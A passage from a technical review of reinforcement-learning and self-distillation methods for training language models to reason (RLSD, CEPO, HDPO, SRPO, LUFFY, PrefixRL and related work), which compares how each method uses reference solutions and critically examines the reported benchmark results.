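Suppose a student opens by factoring half the time and by expanding half the time, and succeeds equally often either way. In GRPO the two openings get equal credit, so the updates cancel on average and the split stays even. But suppose the reference makes the teacher favour factoring, so that in correct rollouts factoring gets 1.1 times A and expanding gets 0.9 times A. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the average update raises the logit of factoring in proportion to 0.05A and lowers that of expanding by the same amount. Expanding becomes less likely even though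 every correct rollout containing it earned positive credit. Wrong rollouts add to the effect because they penalise expanding more. The reference therefore still influences which opening the student prefers, though far less than in OPSD.

### The experiment on problems with images

Yang and colleagues tested RLSD on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. They trained it on problems that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, had failed in all four attempts. The table shows accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning about images.

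| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | OPSD | SDPO | GRPO + OPSD | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 62.44 | 65.11 | 63.82 | 65.11 | 63.22 | 67.22 |
| MathVista | 73.80 | 76.20 | 75.10 | 74.00 | 75.90 | 78.10 |
| MathVision | 47.37 | 48.82 | 47.53 | 47.27 | 48.52 | 52.73 |
| ZeroBench | 19.76 | 22.60 | 21.06 | 25.15 | 22.16 | 24.85 |
| WeMath | 54.10 | 56.57 | 54.95 | 52.19 | 54.76 | 58.00 |
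| Average | 51.49 | 53.86 | 52.49 | 52.74 | 52.91 | 56.18 |

RLSD beat GRPO on every benchmark, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and scored higher after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400. It also needed the least privileged information. Its teacher had only the final answer, while OPSD's had full solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model. GRPO + OPSD, which adds the two losses with a tuned weight, averaged below GRPO alone. The comparison with OPSD and SDPO is less controlled than the one with GRPO, because OPSD and SDPO ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate, following their original settings.

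RLSD makes a puzzlingly small change to GRPO. The mixing coefficient λ starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero over the first 50 of the 200 steps. The teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10 per cent at the start and 5 per cent at step 25, and from step 50 onwards RLSD is identical to GRPO. Averaged over the whole run, the largest possible adjustment is 1.25 per cent. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of the weights reached the clip, so most adjustments were smaller than the maximum.

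So small an adjustment could be worth 2.3 points if the early training steps matter most. GRPO's predictions quickly became more certain, while RLSD's kept more of their initial spread, and a model that keeps more options open may go on finding new correct solutions after the guidance has stopped. But any small variation in the weights might produce the same pattern, even without an informed teacher. The main experiments don't include a run with the same weights shuffled among the tokens, which would separate these explanations, or repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much of the lead is chance. The result is therefore better evidence for RLSD as a whole than for the teacher's judgement of individual tokens.

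### Contrasting right and wrong answers

In *CEPO*, Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) agree that the reward should set the direction of each update and the teacher only its size, but they think RLSD's ratio is a poor measure. A token can become more likely merely because the prompt contains an answer, whether right or wrong. Their method, Contrastive Evidence Policy Optimization, therefore uses two teachers. One has the correct answer in its prompt, and the other has a wrong answer from one of the student's failed rollouts. The new ratio divides the first teacher's probability for the token by the second's and no longer includes the student's.

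For the earlier token, with P_S = 0.2 and P_T = 0.5, RLSD's ratio is 2.5 regardless of what the wrong-answer teacher predicts. If that teacher also gives the token 0.5, CEPO's ratio is 1 and the token counts as filler. If it gives 0.1, CEPO's ratio is 5. Heakl and colleagues prove that CEPO gives a token in a correct rollout more weight than RLSD exactly when the wrong answer makes the token less likely than it was under the student. But the proof applies to weights before clipping, and they clip weights to between 0.5 and 1.5, so 2.5 and 5 both become 1.5. For a token like this one, the practical difference is that CEPO withholds extra credit from filler.

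The 2B and 4B Qwen3-VL models were trained for 50 steps on 3,000 geometry problems and tested on five other benchmarks. With the 2B model, CEPO averaged 43.43, GRPO 41.17 and the untrained model 39.73. With the 4B model, CEPO averaged 60.56, GRPO 57.43 and the untrained model 58.36, so GRPO made that model slightly worse. OPSD and SDPO ended below the untrained model at both sizes. CEPO's second teacher adds little training time, since a run took 6 hours 34 minutes with CEPO and 5 hours 58 minutes with GRPO.

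This result is weakened by CEPO's learning rate, which was five times that of the other methods and could alone produce a lead in a run of only 50 steps. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because the choice of reference also mattered. When the teachers' prompts contained only the first or last part of a rollout instead of a bare answer, the average fell to between 40 and 41, below GRPO. But other reasonable settings of λ gave 41.25 and 41.40, barely above GRPO, and Heakl and colleagues compared these settings on the same five benchmarks they used for the headline figures.

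A side result in CEPO supports the broader view. In SDPO, using the current student as the teacher made training diverge. In CEPO, the same choice scored best, at 43.43, compared with 42.74 for a teacher updated every 25 steps and 42.18 for a frozen one. The gaps are small, but it makes sense that training didn't collapse if the teacher only scales the updates, because the student is then not trained to match a target that changes as it does.

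### RLSD in other hands

Heakl and colleagues ran RLSD as a baseline. Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same in *H²SD*, using text-only logic puzzles and mathematics. Both got much less favourable results for RLSD than the original paper reported.

| Experiment | Model | GRPO | RLSD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.86 | 56.18 | +2.32 |
| Heakl and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | 41.17 | 40.97 | −0.20 |
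| Heakl and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.43 | 58.51 | +1.08 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.60 | 35.78 | −0.82 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 27.21 | 25.12 | −2.09 |

(For the 2B model, Heakl and colleagues give RLSD's average as 40.05, but their five scores average 40.97.)

RLSD beat GRPO in one of the four re-tests. Both groups that ran them were promoting their own methods and had less reason to tune RLSD carefully. Neither followed the original recipe exactly. Heakl and colleagues used the wider clip, and Cai and colleagues gave the teacher a written hint from a stronger model instead of the bare answer. Still, a robust gain should have survived these changes more often. Yang and colleagues mention consistent preliminary gains on text, video and other model families but give no figures.

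### Does a likelier token deserve more credit?

All of these weights rest on the premise that a token made likelier by the reference did more to produce the right answer. One of Cai and colleagues' experiments shows how much depends on what else is in the teacher's prompt. They used a version of the weighting in which, for correct rollouts, the teacher sees the student's own successful solution. Accuracy on Sudoku was 27.5 per cent. When they added an instruction to rephrase the solution, it rose to 55.0 per cent, compared with 21.5 for GRPO. (On Calcudoku, a related arithmetic puzzle, the instruction added only 1.3 points.)

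The Sudoku result is good evidence that token weights can matter a great deal, but it fits poorly with the evidence interpretation. The teacher had the same correct solution in its prompt both times, so the difference can't come from access to the answer. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the rephrasing teacher favoured decisive digit placements and marked down repeated checks that began with "but" or "wait". The weights seem to have measured whether a token would be kept in a tidy rewrite, which may be useful to reward but isn't the probability of the answer.

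Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, give another reason for doubt. They start from the same application of Bayes' theorem and observe that a token can look like evidence for success on almost any problem. In their coding example, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. In Yang and colleagues' own illustration, by contrast, RLSD gives less credit to "Looking at the image, I see" than to the final subtraction. Each is a single example, so neither shows how common the problem is.

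Shen and colleagues' correction, CREDIT, computes the teacher's probability for the token a second time with an unrelated problem swapped in, then subtracts a tenth of the logarithm of that probability from the usual log ratio. Suppose giving the teacher the reference raises its probability for both "import" and "contiguous" from 0.2 to 0.5, so each has a log ratio of 0.92. If the probability of "import" stays at 0.5 under the unrelated problem, its score becomes 0.99. If the probability of "contiguous" drops to 0.001, its score becomes 1.61.

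They applied the correction to SDPO, where the ratio also sets the direction, so this tests the premise, not RLSD. Across four science subjects and tool use, CREDIT averaged 67.0 per cent with Qwen3-8B, compared with SDPO's 66.0. With Olmo-3-7B the averages were 68.2 and 63.8, but more than half of that lead came from biology, where both scores are uncertain by more than 11 points either way. Stronger corrections made the coding results steadily worse, whereas removing more of the generic credit should have helped if it were pure noise. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because pairing one problem with another's feedback gives the teacher a prompt unlike its usual prompts. The generic credit appears to be real, but the evidence that it does much harm is modest.

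Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, drop the premise altogether. Their method, SC-GRPO, also multiplies GRPO's advantage by a weight for each token, but the weight depends on how far the reference shifts the teacher's whole prediction at that position. It makes no difference whether the token that the student wrote became likelier or less likely. If D is the forward KL from teacher to student, the weight is

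f = D / (D + c)

where c is normally the 75th percentile of D across the batch. Three quarters of the tokens therefore keep less than half of their GRPO update. This is a much heavier intervention than RLSD's 10 per cent, and it doesn't fade out. The reference is another correct rollout by the student, so the method needs no answer key beyond the verifier's.

The two rules can give opposite results. When a correct rollout reaches the answer by a different route from the reference, RLSD gives less credit to the tokens where it diverges, because the reference makes them less likely, while SC-GRPO gives them more credit, because the prediction changes most there. RLSD has the advantage in a wrong rollout, because it reduces the penalty on a step that the reference supports, whereas SC-GRPO can concentrate the penalty on that step.

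SC-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average avg@8 to 47.4 across two AIME contests, LiveCodeBench and two agent benchmarks, compared with 39.4 for GRPO and 41.6 for DAPO. Its pass@8 was also higher than GRPO's, at 64.1 compared with 53.3, so the gain didn't come from narrowing the range of solutions. Shan and colleagues didn't run RLSD, and no experiment here compares the two kinds of weight with everything else held equal. Their result shows that a large improvement over GRPO is possible without treating likelihood as a measure of quality. The reference may be most useful for identifying which decisions matter, with the reward used to determine whether they were good.

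Their ablations on LiveCodeBench also give a rough idea of the noise. In one run they applied the weights only to groups in which every rollout was correct. Those groups have zero advantages, so the run should have matched GRPO's score of 39.6, but it scored 40.2. Weighting the groups with at least two successes and at least one failure gave 41.4, a gain of 1.8 points over GRPO.

The other half of SC-GRPO's lead on that benchmark came from problems on which every rollout failed, and it brought the score to 43.2. Weighting has no effect on these problems because the weight multiplies an advantage of zero. Shan and colleagues gave the failed rollouts a small artificial advantage for differing from a randomly chosen failed attempt, which encourages variety without indicating what a correct solution looks like. Such problems can make up most of the training data. In Cai and colleagues' Sudoku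 experiment, 55.5 per cent of the groups contained no correct rollout at the start of training.

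## The case for using the reference only where the reward fails, and then withdrawing it

Methods that only reweight GRPO's advantages, such as RLSD, can't help with problems where every attempt fails. Another group of methods leaves GRPO unchanged where it works and uses the reference where it doesn't. On this view, once the student sometimes solves a problem by itself, it can learn from the reward, and further guidance may hold it back.

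### Answering with the solution in view

Ding (2026), in *HDPO*, applies this idea to all-fail problems alone. Hybrid Distillation Policy Optimization (HDPO) adds four steps to an ordinary GRPO update:

1. Find the problems in the batch on which all sixteen rollouts failed.
2. Put the reference solution in the prompt and have the same model answer those problems again.
3. Keep only the answers that the verifier marks as correct.
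4. Train the student, without the solution in its prompt, to match the informed copy's token probabilities along those answers.

The total loss is GRPO's loss plus λ times the distillation loss, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the informed copy's 64 most likely tokens. This copy serves as a teacher that has more information than the student but is no more capable. Unlike in OPSD and SDPO, the teacher also writes the text the student trains on, because the student has produced nothing correct to learn from. As in π-Distill, this brings back some exposure bias.

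Ding justifies the filter in step 3 by starting from the ideal teacher described earlier, which reweights the student's rollouts by exp(R/β). In the earlier example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise the teacher's success rate from 48 to more than 99.9 per cent. As β approaches zero, the teacher produces only correct rollouts, in the same relative proportions as the student does. Sampling from the student and discarding the failures gives the same distribution. On an all-fail problem this would leave nothing, so Ding samples from the informed copy instead. The surviving rollouts then follow the best possible policy for the same objective, except that the KL penalty measures distance from the informed copy.

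The filter is a sensible precaution, but this argument is weaker than it seems. The policy is optimal relative to a model that can see the solution, but the student can't see it. A rollout with faulty reasoning can also pass the filter by copying the final answer from the prompt. And the student has to match the informed copy's probabilities at each position, which the filter doesn't change when it selects texts. Those probabilities can still favour a next token that would have led to a wrong answer.

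Ding trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for 2,000 steps on OpenMathInstruct-2, a large collection of mathematics problems, and ran every configuration on both H200 and H100 GPUs. The table gives each configuration's best score on 2,048 held-out problems during training, with the H200 result first. The informed copy either kept its initial parameters (frozen) or shared the student's latest ones (current).

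| Method | λ | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 65.2 / 65.1 | 77.5 / 77.4 | 82.3 / 82.2 |
| HDPO, frozen copy | 0.01 | 65.2 / 64.8 | 78.1 / 77.7 | 82.2 / 82.5 |
| HDPO, current copy | 0.01 | 65.1 / 65.0 | 78.6 / 77.8 | 82.7 / 82.1 |
| HDPO, frozen copy | 0.1 | 63.0 / 63.4 | 78.1 / 78.6 | 84.0 / 83.7 |
| HDPO, current copy | 0.1 | 62.9 / 63.4 | 78.6 / 78.3 | 83.6 / 83.6 |

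In the abstract, Ding claims gains of 0.8 to 1.1 points in pass@4 and 0.4 to 1.7 in pass@8, but the H200 results range from 0.6 to 1.1 and from −0.1 to 1.7. With λ at 0.01, the gains are about as large as the noise. Ding acknowledges that the main configuration, the current copy with λ at 0.01, gained 1.1 points in pass@4 on one kind of GPU and 0.4 on the other, although the two runs differed only in how the hardware rounds arithmetic.

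Raising λ to 0.1 had a more consistent effect. Pass@8 rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points in all four runs, while pass@1, which Ding calls greedy accuracy, fell by about 2 points. Ding suggests that distillation teaches the student several strategies for a problem and that a small model can't keep them all coherent. This would make a single attempt less reliable but increase the chance that at least one of eight is correct. Ding tested only one model size, so it isn't clear whether a larger model would face the same trade-off.

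ReLIFT, which Lu Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work in a similar way. According to Ding, Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning works well on easier questions but that supervised fine-tuning is crucial for the hardest. ReLIFT therefore alternates between the two, fine-tuning on high-quality solutions to questions that the model can't currently solve. These solutions come from an outside source rather than an informed copy, so training can use a solution even when the model would fail with that solution in its prompt. However, the student has to imitate someone else's writing, and fine-tuning of that kind made every model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments worse.

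### Sending wrong rollouts to the teacher

The reward can also be a poor guide on problems that the student sometimes solves, because it marks a failed attempt as wrong without locating the error. In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose Sample-Routed Policy Optimization (SRPO), which uses GRPO for the correct rollouts in each group and SDPO's informed teacher for the wrong ones.

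SDPO learns faster than GRPO at first but often collapses later. Li and colleagues blame part of the collapse on how SDPO treats correct rollouts. The teacher's reference is another correct rollout from the same group, so SDPO pushes a student that has already solved the problem towards a different solution that earned the same reward. On chemistry questions with Qwen3-8B, applying SDPO only to wrong rollouts kept most of its benefit, while applying it only to correct ones lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

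In the earlier group with two successes in eight, SRPO keeps GRPO's advantage of +1.73 for the two correct rollouts. For the six failures, it replaces the uniform −0.58 with the teacher's token-by-token corrections. As the student fails less often, the teacher's share of the training shrinks without any schedule. At the start of the chemistry run, about 40 per cent of rollouts received the teacher's corrections.

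The second cause Li and colleagues identify is that the teacher's predictions become less certain as training goes on. SRPO therefore weights each correction in proportion to exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. A token gets twice as much weight when the teacher is certain as when it is evenly split between two options. However, certainty doesn't guarantee that a correction is right, since a teacher with a complete solution in its prompt may be certain only because it can copy the next word.

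The table shows the best avg@16 that each method reached within a given training time, averaged over four science subjects and tool use. Before training, the 8B model averaged 49.5 and the 4B model 50.8.

| Model | Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 61.8 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
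| Qwen3-4B | SDPO | 65.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | SRPO | 65.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

SRPO had the best average at every point, but the test sets are small. Biology has 50 questions and chemistry, the largest, has 210. The learning rates also differed, with SRPO's five times GRPO's and half of SDPO's.

An ablation with the 8B model gives better evidence for the routing itself. Li and colleagues compared routing without the entropy weights to a blend that applied both signals to every rollout, with 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO's advantage and 10 per cent on the teacher's. The blend was slightly ahead after one hour, at 67.2 against 66.5, but after ten hours routing led by 75.6 to 72.3. The entropy weights added another 1.8 points.

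SRPO doesn't help with problems where every rollout fails, because it has no correct rollout to use as a reference and falls back to GRPO for the whole group. HDPO acts only on these groups, so a training program could use both methods without overlap between HDPO and SRPO's teacher, but neither paper tests the combination.

In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (SDPG), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice. They add the informed teacher's guidance only to rollouts with a positive advantage, which are the correct ones in a mixed group. They worry that a teacher reading a wrong rollout may still favour steps that look plausible at that point, so the guidance would reinforce steps that the reward discourages. SDPG also gives no guidance when every rollout fails.

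The two choices can't both be right in general. Li and colleagues compared them directly, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test their gate separately, so the evidence favours guiding the wrong rollouts. But that evidence comes from one subject and one model, and the two methods use different references. SDPG's teacher sees the correct answer and a solution written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and is instructed to find another approach if possible. Its guidance also has a weight of at most 0.001. Training correct rollouts towards this teacher may do less harm than training them to resemble one particular alternative solution.

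### When to withdraw the teacher

SDPG also changes the weight of the guidance over its 400 training steps:

weight at step k = 0.001 × min(1, k/50) × min(1, (400 − k)/350)

The weight climbs from zero to 0.001 at step 50, falls to half of that by step 225, and returns to zero at the end. The slow start gives the model time to find some correct rollouts using the reward. The weight then declines because of the imitation gap, since a constant weight would keep pulling the student towards predictions it can't match.

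With Qwen3-4B, the better of two SDPG versions averaged 52.2 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023, compared with 49.7 for RLSD and 41.2 for GRPO. This is a much better result for RLSD than in most of the re-tests described earlier, although GRPO may have been at a disadvantage because the GRPO-trained model wrote the longest answers and training limited answers to 4,096 tokens. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed the guidance from SDPG, the early lead on AIME disappeared. But they didn't compare their schedule with a constant weight, so the experiment supports using guidance more than it supports withdrawing it.

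Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, did compare schedules, using a teacher that was stronger but no better informed. In their main experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each position in the student's rollout, the teacher supplies its single most likely next token, and training makes that token more likely while GRPO continues as usual. They tried four schedules for the weight of this guidance:

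- 0.002 throughout.
- 0.002 at the start, falling to zero at the last step.
- 0.002 at the start, falling to zero at step 200.
- 0.02 at the start, falling to zero at step 200.

The third schedule reached the highest training reward. The constant weight did well at first and then levelled off, while the tenfold higher weight kept the reward low early in training. The second schedule also ended with a lower reward than the third, which suggests that the student benefits from a period of training on the reward alone.

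Benchmark scores show the same pattern as training reward. On mathematics, the average was 43.4 for a version of GRPO without a teacher, 44.1 with a constant weight on the teacher and 45.6 when the teacher was withdrawn at step 200. Outside mathematics, the averages were 52.1, 56.0 and 56.8. Withdrawal therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain in mathematics but less than a fifth of the gain elsewhere.

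Liu, Jiao and colleagues argue for withdrawing this kind of teacher because rigid guidance restricts exploration. A student that always follows its teacher has little chance of finding something better. The imitation gap can't be the reason for withdrawing the teacher, since in theory a student could learn to match it completely.

A fixed schedule requires someone to choose in advance when to withdraw the guidance. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes that decision during training, because the gap between student and teacher stopped shrinking anywhere from step 50 to step 90, depending on the model and task. The experiments used agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The teacher was the same size as the student, but its prompt contained written advice about the task. Yu and colleagues first trained the teacher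 with the reward to use that advice, so it was stronger as well as better informed.

The student then learns from the reward and the teacher together. Every five steps, the program checks two conditions, and it removes the teacher permanently once both hold:

- The average gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities has stopped shrinking.
- The student's success rate over the last two checks is at least 90 per cent of the teacher's.

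Yu and colleagues take the first condition as a sign that the guidance either has little left to add or has begun to conflict with the reward. The second condition prevents random fluctuations from ending the guidance too soon. They varied both conditions with Qwen2.5-3B on ALFWorld, where the teacher succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time.

| Step at which the teacher leaves | Student's success rate (per cent) |
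|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO alone) | 75.0 |
| 50 | 89.0 |
| 55 | 90.6 |
| 60 (standard settings) | 93.8 |
| 65 | 89.1 |
| 75 | 91.4 |
| 95 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 89.0 |
| Never | 82.8 |

Every run that removed the teacher partway did better than having no teacher and better than keeping it throughout. This is the clearest evidence for withdrawal in any of these experiments, but it doesn't show that the timing has to be precise. The peak at step 60, with lower scores five steps either side, looks like chance, because the scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, on which a result of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The benefit was also unusually large here. Removing the teacher gained 11.0 points over keeping it, compared with 2.3 to 5.9 points in the other five combinations of three model sizes and two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues tested.

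Training the teacher first made at least as much difference. The 3B student reached only 78.1 per cent when its teacher was an untrained copy with the same advice in its prompt. HDPO, SRPO and SDPG all use informed copies without training them first. Those copies may need the training less, because following a worked solution to the problem is easier than applying general advice.

*ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gradually shifts weight from the teacher to the reward, keeping a small teacher weight at the end to stop the student from drifting. It also trains agents, but its teachers are merely stronger models. A 4B Qwen3 model already trained with GRPO taught students of 0.6B and 1.7B, and a 30B model taught a 4B student. Averaged over three benchmarks, ATOD's success rates were 2.9 to 6.7 points higher than those of distillation alone.

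Tan and colleagues also tried an abrupt switch with the 1.7B student on ALFWorld, using only distillation for 80 steps and then only GRPO for 80. This did worse than ATOD, but the comparison doesn't show that the abruptness was the cause. The student in that run had no reward before the switch, and ATOD also concentrates its guidance on turns where the student is uncertain or disagrees with the teacher. RetireOPD also removes its teacher abruptly, with good results, but its student learns from the reward from the start.

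ATOD got the best result in eight of the nine combinations of student and benchmark. The exception was the 4B student on WebShop, which reached 82.0 per cent with GRPO alone but 78.9 with ATOD. Its 30B teacher scored only 75.8, so a larger teacher isn't necessarily better at every task.

### Whether the student can use a solution it could not find

A drawback of reserving the reference for all-fail problems is that the student is least able to work out for itself what the reference adds on these problems. If a student nearly solves a problem, seeing the solution changes few of its predictions, and it can probably learn to make most of those changes without it. If the student never solves the problem, the solution may contain a step that nothing in the problem would lead it to consider, and distillation may then only teach it to guess.

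Ding's theoretical analysis gives some support to this worry. It shows that

KL(P_T ‖ P_S) ≤ (L × Δ)² / 2

where Δ is how far the solution shifts the model's input and L is how strongly the model's raw scores respond to such a shift. Ding uses the result to defend self-distillation, because the corresponding limit for a separate teacher has an extra term for the mismatch between the two models. But a lower limit on the gap doesn't prove that the gap itself is smaller. Ding's own reading of the bound is that distillation gets harder the more the solution changes the prediction, which is likely to be most on hard problems. The informed copy can also fail often on such problems, and if all its attempts fail, HDPO has nothing to distil.

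SRPO largely avoids this difficulty because its reference is a solution that the student wrote from the problem alone. But this reference exists only if the student has already solved the problem, in which case GRPO can learn from it too.

The best defence of HDPO is that the student only needs to succeed often enough to learn from the reward, even if it never matches the informed copy. Suppose a problem requires an unusual substitution, which the student tries once in a thousand attempts and which always solves this problem. Only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight rollouts will contain a success. If distillation raises the chance of trying the substitution to one in fifty, 15 per cent of groups will contain one. GRPO can then reinforce the substitution on problems where it works and discourage it elsewhere. Any bad guesses the student picked up would matter less, provided that the guidance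 stops and training on the reward continues long enough to correct them.

HDPO's higher pass@8 and lower pass@1 are expected halfway through this process. To complete it, Ding proposes returning the former all-fail problems to GRPO after a delay. This would check that the new strategies have lasted and use the reward to make the best of them more reliable. Ding leaves that experiment to future work and doesn't report how many of the all-fail problems the student had learned to solve.

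## The case for putting parts of the reference into the model's attempts

HDPO needs an informed copy of the student and a second loss to make a reference solution useful on a problem where every attempt fails. A simpler remedy is to place a correct attempt, or the beginning of one, among the student's own attempts and then apply GRPO. On this view, a failing group lacks only a successful attempt. Once the group has one, GRPO can train the student on it without a teacher's token probabilities as a target.

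### One borrowed solution in a group of eight

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called LUFFY. The student writes seven rollouts for each problem, and the group's eighth member is a stored solution, or trace, from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Yan and colleagues discarded traces that ran past 8,192 tokens or failed the verifier, so every remaining trace earns a reward of 1.

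DeepSeek-R1 solved each problem without a reference in its prompt, so copying its traces doesn't create the imitation gap that arises when the teacher sees the reference.

Suppose all seven of the student's rollouts fail. The trace then gets the same advantage as any lone success in a group of eight, +2.65, and each of the student's rollouts gets −0.38. But here the student didn't write the successful text. Everything that the update reinforces is DeepSeek-R1's work, and the student's own rollouts only lose probability. LUFFY has no distillation loss, yet on this problem all of the positive signal is imitation. (In their own runs, Yan and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages are then +0.875 and −0.125, which keeps the ratio of seven to one.)

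The trace loses influence as the student improves. If the student solves three of its seven rollouts, the trace accounts for a quarter of the group's positive advantage. If it solves all seven, every reward is equal and the trace has no effect. LUFFY therefore needs no schedule for withdrawing the guidance, but the guidance continues indefinitely on problems the student never solves. Early in training, the student's answers grew towards the length of the traces, and its reward dipped before recovering.

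### Making unlikely tokens count

GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the student's current probability for that token divided by the student's probability when it generated the rollout. This ratio corrects for small changes in the student when several updates use the same rollouts. For a trace from DeepSeek-R1, the denominator should be the probability that DeepSeek-R1 gave the token. If DeepSeek-R1 gave it 0.8 and the student gives it 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, because the student would generate that token a quarter as often as DeepSeek-R1.

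LUFFY sets the denominator to 1, so the ratio is the student's probability, 0.2. This is practical because the two models divide text into different tokens, and public collections of traces don't include the probabilities. The choice is also partly justified because a file with one trace per problem resembles the output of a model that always writes that trace. Yan and colleagues prove that updates with bounded ratios converge to a point where the gradient is zero, which needn't be a good model.

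Using the student's probability as the ratio gives more weight to trace tokens that the student is already likely to produce. A token with a probability of 0.9 receives ninety times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, although the second is more likely to contain something new. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the model trained this way learned quickly at first, but its predictions soon became nearly certain and its scores levelled off.

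They therefore replace the ratio x with f(x) = x/(x + 0.1). In the update rule for both signals given earlier, the weight on a trace token changes from A × P_S to

w_t = A × 0.1 × P_S / (P_S + 0.1)²

The table shows what multiplies A at different probabilities.

| Student's probability for the token | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
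| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Shaping strengthens the update on tokens to which the student assigns a probability below about 0.22 and weakens it on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning would use a weight of 1 in every row, so it pushes far harder on low-probability tokens. In the all-fail group, a trace token with probability 0.01 gets +0.22 after shaping, compared with −0.38 for each token in the failed rollouts. Only the trace provides a positive signal in that group, but its push on any one unlikely token is moderate.

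### LUFFY against reward alone and against imitation

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps on problems from a set of 45,000. The table compares LUFFY with reinforcement learning on the student's own rollouts and with three other ways of using the same traces. The mathematics column shows the average score on six benchmarks, and the last column shows the average on three tests of science and general knowledge.

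| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the traces | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a fine-tuning loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY beat reinforcement learning alone by 4.6 points in mathematics but by only 0.5 elsewhere. The larger gains in the abstract, 6.4 and 6.2 points, are measured against models that other groups had released. LUFFY has a clearer advantage over imitation. Fine-tuning on the traces lowered scores outside mathematics by about 10 points, and a further stage of reinforcement learning didn't restore them. The two stages together took 130 hours on eight GPUs, while LUFFY took 77.

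Adding the trace without shaping gave an average of 44.4, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. Shaping raised it to 47.8, and removing GRPO's limit on large changes raised it further to 50.1. Neither change helped when the group contained no trace, so the gain depends on combining them with the trace. Yan and colleagues compared five values for the constant in the shaping function and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy, 50.1. That figure matches the headline result, which suggests they chose the constant on the test benchmarks. If so, the result is slightly inflated.

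The best evidence that a correct solution taken from a reference can help a model start learning comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. On a harder set of problems, its training reward fell to zero with reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily with LUFFY.

LUFFY's student imitates DeepSeek-R1 a lot, although Yan and colleagues describe the imitation as selective. They used BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, to compare the students' answers to 1,000 new problems with DeepSeek-R1's. The fine-tuned student scored 57.5, LUFFY's 44.8 and the one trained with reinforcement learning alone 8.8. LUFFY's student kept more variety than the fine-tuned one. When Yan and colleagues made sampling more random, the LUFFY student's pass@8 rose, while the fine-tuned student's fell.

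### Starting partway through a solution

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reuse your FLOPs* against training on such traces at all. A trace that solves a hard problem is usually one the student would almost never write. In their experiments, fine-tuning on these traces sharply reduced the variety of the student's later attempts, and training on them with importance ratios made the gradients unstable. Their method, PrefixRL, gives the student the opening of a trace and trains only on the student's continuation.

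They chose 1,000 problems that Llama-3.1-8B, after preliminary training on long reasoning texts, had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They then kept sampling from the initial model until it produced one correct trace for each problem. From each trace they cut three prefixes, at random points between 40 and 80 per cent of its length. They trained on four versions of each problem, three with a prefix and one without, using eight rollouts per version. The student's updates exclude the prefix tokens, so the loss never rewards copying them.

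On the five problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix from the reference solution included a decisive step, then jumped. After that point, some rollouts succeed and others fail, so the correctness reward can provide a training signal.

One theoretical example is a hidden string of binary digits, with a reward only for getting all of them right. A random guess at twenty digits succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the model is given the first nineteen as a prefix, a random guess at the last digit succeeds half the time. Once the model has learned the last digit, it can learn the nineteenth from a prefix of eighteen, and so on back to the start. Without prefixes, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the string.

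Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change the goal, because any model with the best possible score on the combined set also has the best possible score on the bare problems. The proof assumes that some model could write every stored trace with certainty. A model that had memorised the training solutions would satisfy this assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about new problems. It also applies only to models with the best possible score, which training may not reach.

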